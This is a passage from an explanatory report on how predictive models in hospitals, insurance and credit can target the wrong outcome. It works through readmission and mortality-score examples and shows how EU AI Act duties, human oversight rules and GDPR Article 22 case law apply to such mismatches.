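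| Question | Who can answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What problem does the sponsor want to solve? | Medical director | Too many patients come back after discharge |
| What exactly does the model predict? | Vendor | An unplanned return within 30 days |
| What will staff do about a high score? | Nurse manager | Phone the patient two days after discharge |
| How many patients can they phone? | Nurse manager | 20 of the 200 discharged each week |
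| Whom could the target miss? | Patient representative | Sick people who live far from any hospital |
| Could something simpler work? | Pharmacist | Explaining medicines to every patient before discharge |

The medical director's answer could mean two things. Medicare cuts payments to hospitals with too many unplanned returns within 30 days, and if she wants to avoid that penalty, the model's target is close to her goal. She may instead want to help the patients who need it most. A return to hospital is a poor stand-in for need, because it measures use of care. The committee should have her choose between these goals and record her answer.

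Even if she only wants fewer returns, the model may select the wrong people. Suppose the 20 patients with the highest scores each have a 50% chance of returning. Most have advanced heart failure, and a phone call lowers their risk to 45%. Another 20 each have a 25% risk, mainly because they are confused about their pills, and a call lowers it to 10%. Calling the first group prevents one return a week, while calling the second prevents three. A model that predicts returns perfectly would still rank the first group higher.

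A simulation can reveal this before the hospital spends money, but only if someone has estimated how much a call helps each kind of patient. The hospital could make that estimate by phoning a random selection of patients for a few months and comparing how many of them return with how many of the others do. The committee might then redefine the tool to predict who would benefit from a call, or drop it and pay for the pharmacist's time.

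The checklist by Wang and colleagues would help this committee work out whom the target could miss. Users state what the model predicts, how the hospital will use it and which groups might lose out, then collect the available evidence before answering questions about bias. One researcher assessed each of the four readmission models, and at least two others checked the answers. Two simple scores, LACE and HOSPITAL, had the greatest potential for bias, and a model called HATRIX raised the fewest concerns. But HATRIX predicts all readmissions, whereas the other three predict unplanned ones, so its target is the furthest from what Medicare penalises. A committee that picked the model with the best overall assessment could therefore get the least suitable target for avoiding a penalty.

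A later question on the checklist is whether using a model might worsen disparities even if its predictions are equally accurate for every group. The nurse manager is better placed to answer this than the data scientist, because it is about the action taken on the predictions. For example, the phone calls won't reach patients without a reliable phone, however well the model ranks them.

Hospitals seldom publish their decisions to reject AI tools. Stanford's team reported on six FURM assessments, after which two tools had moved on to planning and implementation. Stanford may not have rejected the other four, since a project can also stall for lack of money or staff. In 2020, a University of Michigan committee that oversees clinical AI switched off a sepsis model's alerts after COVID-19 changed which patients had fevers. It acted because the alerts had become unreliable, not because it doubted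 the model's target.

An example from San Francisco comes closer to a redefinition. In 2020, three physicians at the University of California wrote in Health Affairs about a commercial model that predicted which patients would miss an appointment. Clinics could use it to double-book patients with high scores, who would then face crowded clinics and longer waits if they turned up. The physicians argued for using the prediction to help these patients attend, for instance with reminders. The model would still predict missed appointments, but clinics would respond differently, so a patient wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary phone call instead of a long wait.

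### What accreditors advise and hospitals report

The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, so its advice is influential even when voluntary. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The two organisations said detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

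A hospital with a careful committee would probably do well on all seven, but none of them covers whether a tool predicts the right thing. That question fits most naturally in the assessment of risk and bias, as in the checklist by Wang and colleagues.

Surveys have the same gap. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 American hospitals for Health Affairs and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. A federal summary of the 2024 survey reported that about four in five hospitals using such models evaluated them for accuracy and about three in four for bias. It is unclear how thorough these evaluations were. A hospital can test the readmission model's accuracy locally by comparing its scores with its own patients' returns, but in doing so it accepts the vendor's choice of what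 to predict.

Hospitals could also learn things from their reviewers' decisions that these surveys don't ask about. Nonalgorithmic describes early results in Texas from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. Medicare could see this disagreement only because somebody had recorded both decisions, and its size is a strong reason to find out why it occurred.

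### Why small hospitals depend on the vendor

In the 2023 survey, 79% of the hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from the company that supplied their record system. Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Small independent hospitals usually meet none of these conditions.

An audit at Stanford, published in 2022, took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months. Lu and colleagues examined two models, one from the record vendor Epic and one from Stanford, that select patients for a conversation about their wishes near the end of life. As an independent measure, they asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within a given period. Among general hospital patients whose deaths would not have surprised their clinicians, Epic's model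 identified 20% and Stanford's 69%. The audit tested only how well the models matched clinicians' expectations of death. To find out whether expected death is the right way to choose people for the conversation, the team would have had to ask patients whether they wanted one.

A small hospital may also have too few patients for a useful test. Suppose it discharges 800 people a year, 80 of them from a minority group, and 10 of those 80 return within 30 days. The observed rate is 12.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 22%. If the model had predicted 8% or 20%, the hospital couldn't tell whether the prediction was wrong.

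Even the smallest hospital can read the definition of a model's target if the vendor supplies one, since this takes no data and little time. A nurse manager who learns that a "deterioration score" predicts transfer to intensive care can see a problem if her hospital has no intensive care unit. Its sickest patients go to another hospital by ambulance, and the model may not have been trained on any cases like theirs. She can ask the vendor how it counted such patients. Until it answers, she can tell her staff not to treat a low score as a reason to check on a patient less often.

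## European Union law: intended purpose and human oversight

An American nurse manager who asks a vendor how it counted certain patients depends on the vendor's goodwill for an answer. In the European Union, the AI Act will require the makers of many such systems to supply instructions that cover each system's purpose, accuracy and limitations. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

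The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

When one company supplies a model and another uses it, each decides part of the problem definition. Suppose a vendor trains a mortality score on deaths within five years, and a European life insurer buys it to price twenty-year policies. The vendor, as provider, chose what to predict, and the insurer, as deployer, chose which policies to use the score for and how it changes the price. Neither choice is wrong by itself, since the same target would suit a five-year policy, but the target doesn't fit twenty-year policies, and neither company may ever check whether the two match.

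Under the current text of the AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out that text in full. An insurer that used a general-purpose chatbot to assess life insurance applicants would become the provider and have to document the system. The chatbot's original provider would have to help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

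### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The dates below come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Use | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness or credit score | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for people in life and health insurance | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
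| Medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
| Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the credit category | |
| Pricing car and home insurance | No | |
| Managing claims or designing insurance products | No, if the system does nothing else | |

The last row reflects the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), as William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains them. The law firm adds that life and health insurance has no exemption for fraud detection. A pricing system that also looks for fraud remains high-risk unless the fraud function is a separate system with its own purpose. For credit, according to Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance*, the draft also leaves out tools that only set the price of a loan. The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines by February 2, 2026,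 but the draft appeared in May and is not binding. The Commission does not seem to have published a final version by early December.

If the draft stands, the high-risk duties would not apply to a private insurer that uses a model like nH Predict to decide when to stop paying for care, unless the model is a medical device. That decision may matter far more to a patient than the price of her policy. Public health insurers might still have to meet the duties, because another high-risk category covers systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits and services. For most other uses in insurance, supervisors can refer to EIOPA's opinion on AI governance.

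A firm can't avoid the Act's rules for credit and mortality scores by having a person review cases. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a person's assessment. But the exemption doesn't cover any system that profiles people, and scoring an individual applicant is profiling.

Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one standard, on quality management.

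The transition rule could give both the insurer and the vendor a reason to leave a wrong target in place. A system in use before the relevant date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the insurer starts using the mortality score in November 2027, it can keep the five-year target indefinitely without coming under those rules. If the vendor switches to a twenty-year target in 2028, that would presumably be a significant change, and the corrected system would have to comply.

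### Who performs and verifies each duty

The table covers credit and insurance systems. For these, the supervisor is normally the authority that already oversees the bank or insurer.

| Duty | Who performs it | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended purpose (Article 3) | Provider | Provider; a supervisor may inspect |
| Manage risks and test the system (Article 9) | Provider | Provider; a supervisor may inspect |
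| State what the data are meant to measure (Article 10) | Provider | Provider; a supervisor may inspect |
| Record what the system is designed to optimise (Annex IV) | Provider | Provider; a supervisor may inspect |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | Provider; a supervisor may inspect |
| Assign competent people to oversee it (Article 26) | Deployer | Deployer; a supervisor may inspect |
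| Assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Deployer | Deployer, which sends the results to the supervisor |

None of these duties requires anyone outside the provider to test whether the target fits the construct. Providers of credit and insurance systems assess their own compliance, then sign a declaration of conformity that includes the signatory's name and function. A named person therefore vouches for the system's compliance with the Act, but can do so without having compared the target with the construct.

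A supervisor can demand the technical documentation and the training data. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine for most breaches as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But a supervisor may not look at the model's target, since it can act more easily on a complaint or an accident than on a fault nobody has noticed.

Medical devices get more outside scrutiny. A private assessor called a notified body reviews the maker's evidence before a device goes on sale, unless the device is in the lowest risk class. European guidance from 2020 says makers of device software should show a valid association between the software's output and the patient's condition. This closely resembles the test in the document the FDA withdrew in January 2026. A notified body could therefore ask the maker of a deterioration model why transfer to intensive care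 is a good measure of deterioration. It reviews the maker's answer but doesn't normally run its own study. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may then limit some of the AI Act's duties for devices.

### What the vendor has to write down

The five-year score harms some applicants as well as the insurer. Suppose 10,000 people had treatment for a particular cancer last year, and 150 of them die in the first five years. The rest return to roughly normal risk, and 450 of them die in the next fifteen. The table compares them with 10,000 standard customers, using the death rates the pricing actuary expected.

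| | Standard customers | After cancer treatment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 5 years | 50 | 150 | 3.0 |
| Deaths within 20 years | 500 | 600 | 1.2 |

The insurer multiplies its standard price by the five-year ratio. On a €200,000 policy, expected claims are €10,000 for a standard customer and €12,000 for a man who has had this cancer. Ignoring interest and expenses, he pays €30,000, which is €18,000 too much.

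The vendor could notice this when it writes the intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The definition covers sales material as well as the instructions and technical documents. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that providers must describe the purpose clearly and unambiguously. "To price twenty-year life policies" is clear and makes the five-year target look odd, while "to assess mortality risk in life insurance" gives a reader less to compare the target with. If the vendor instead writes "for policies of up to five years", an insurer that prices longer policies breaches its duty to follow the instructions.

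The wording of the intended purpose matters even more because the Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose. If the purpose is broad, it shows when a model's target is too narrow. An American bank's statement of purpose can do the same, but the Act is binding.

Article 9 requires the vendor to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. Setting them early makes it harder to relax a standard after a disappointing trial, but the vendor chooses the metrics. The system may pass easily if the chosen metric is accuracy in predicting deaths within five years. A vendor that treats overcharging people with a medical history as a discrimination risk has a reason to compare prices with deaths over twenty years.

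Article 10 comes closest to regulating the problem definition. It requires the vendor's data practices to cover its assumptions, in particular about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The vendor might write: "Relative risk of death within five years represents relative risk over the whole policy." An actuary could refute that sentence with the table above, but the Act only requires the vendor to formulate the assumption and doesn't explicitly require the vendor to test it. The same article also requires "relevant" and "complete" data, and a supervisor could argue that five years of deaths don't meet that standard for pricing a twenty-year policy. No court can have settled this yet, since the duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

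Under Annex IV, the technical documentation includes the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the system is designed to optimise for. A truthful entry would give the target as death within five years. A supervisor has the right to read this file, but the insurer that bought the score doesn't. The insurer receives the instructions for use, which must contain the purpose, the accuracy figures and any information it needs to interpret the output.

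A vendor's accuracy figures may include what the model predicts, as in "AU-ROC 0.78 for death within five years". If the vendor reports only "AU-ROC 0.78", the insurer's actuary should ask what outcome the model was predicting.

### What the insurer's underwriter has to do

Article 14 governs human oversight, and it applies mainly to the provider. The vendor has to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things:

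- understand its capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override the output "in any particular situation"
- intervene in its operation or stop it

The insurer's underwriter opens the cancer patient's file and sees a relative risk of 3.0. Nothing looks anomalous, because the score is accurate for the next five years. To interpret it correctly, he has to know the period it covers. Article 14 therefore provides a good legal argument for showing the target's definition on the screen. Once he knows the period, he can override the price for this applicant.

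The Act is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias. But it requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of it, and the experiments on general warnings suggest that awareness does little. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often reviewers accept wrong advice. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

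Under Article 26, the insurer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It can meet this duty by appointing an excellent underwriter who has authority over individual prices but not over the model. The 2026 amendment also softened a more general duty to train staff. Firms must now support their employees' knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any specific level.

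Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must tell the provider and the supervisory authority and suspend its use. A cluster of overrides by reviewers in cases involving former cancer patients could be such a reason. Banks and insurers, however, meet the article's monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law, and it isn't obvious how much of the duty to report and suspend still applies to them.

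The insurer must also complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using the score. Article 27 applies to deployers of systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance, and to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most other listed systems. In it, the insurer describes the process, the period and frequency of use, the groups likely to be affected and the harm they may suffer. It also describes the human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

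An insurer that lists people with a medical history among the affected groups might check their prices against long-term deaths and discover the fault. Or it might write "risk of unfair pricing; an underwriter reviews high scores" and send that to the supervisor. The Act doesn't require the supervisor to approve the assessment. It also lets the insurer rely, in similar cases, on an existing assessment by the provider, so the company that chose the target may also be the one that describes the target's risks.

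### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person gives explicit consent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to clarify that a firm can rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

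A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, which the mortality score uses. The insurer would need explicit consent or a specific law that serves a substantial public interest.

Firms often argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a person makes the final decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, limited that defence in *SCHUFA Holding* on December 7, 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant their score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

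The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant couldn't get an explanation from the agency and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

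The ruling did not set a refusal rate above which a bank counts as drawing strongly on a score. Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below a certain value, and the other investigates those applicants and refuses 55. The first bank almost certainly draws strongly on the score, but the second can reasonably argue that it doesn't. The agency's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not know.

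The same reasoning could apply to the vendor's mortality score if the vendor calculates it for each applicant and the insurer nearly always follows it. If the vendor only supplies software, the decision is more likely to be found in the insurer's own process. European data protection authorities said in guidance before the ruling that human involvement has to be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An underwriter who spends only seconds on each score would probably not meet that standard.

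People need to understand a decision before they can contest it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, an authority or court has to weigh the interests on both sides.

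The insurer could tell the man who had cancer that he would have paid the standard price if he hadn't been treated last year. That would be true, and it would help him correct any mistake in his medical record. But he wouldn't learn from it that the score covers only five years, which he needs to know to challenge the price. He could reasonably argue that the "principles" include the outcome the score predicts, but the Court hasn't said so explicitly.

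If an underwriter made a real decision, the man can't rely on Article 22. He may still have a right under Article 86 of the AI Act to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, because that right doesn't depend on full automation. He can also complain to the supervisor.

A successful challenge may lower only one applicant's premium, but EU law also allows approved consumer organisations to bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act and the GDPR. An organisation with data on thousands of former cancer patients could compare the premiums they were charged with how many of them died over twenty years, which no single applicant can do.
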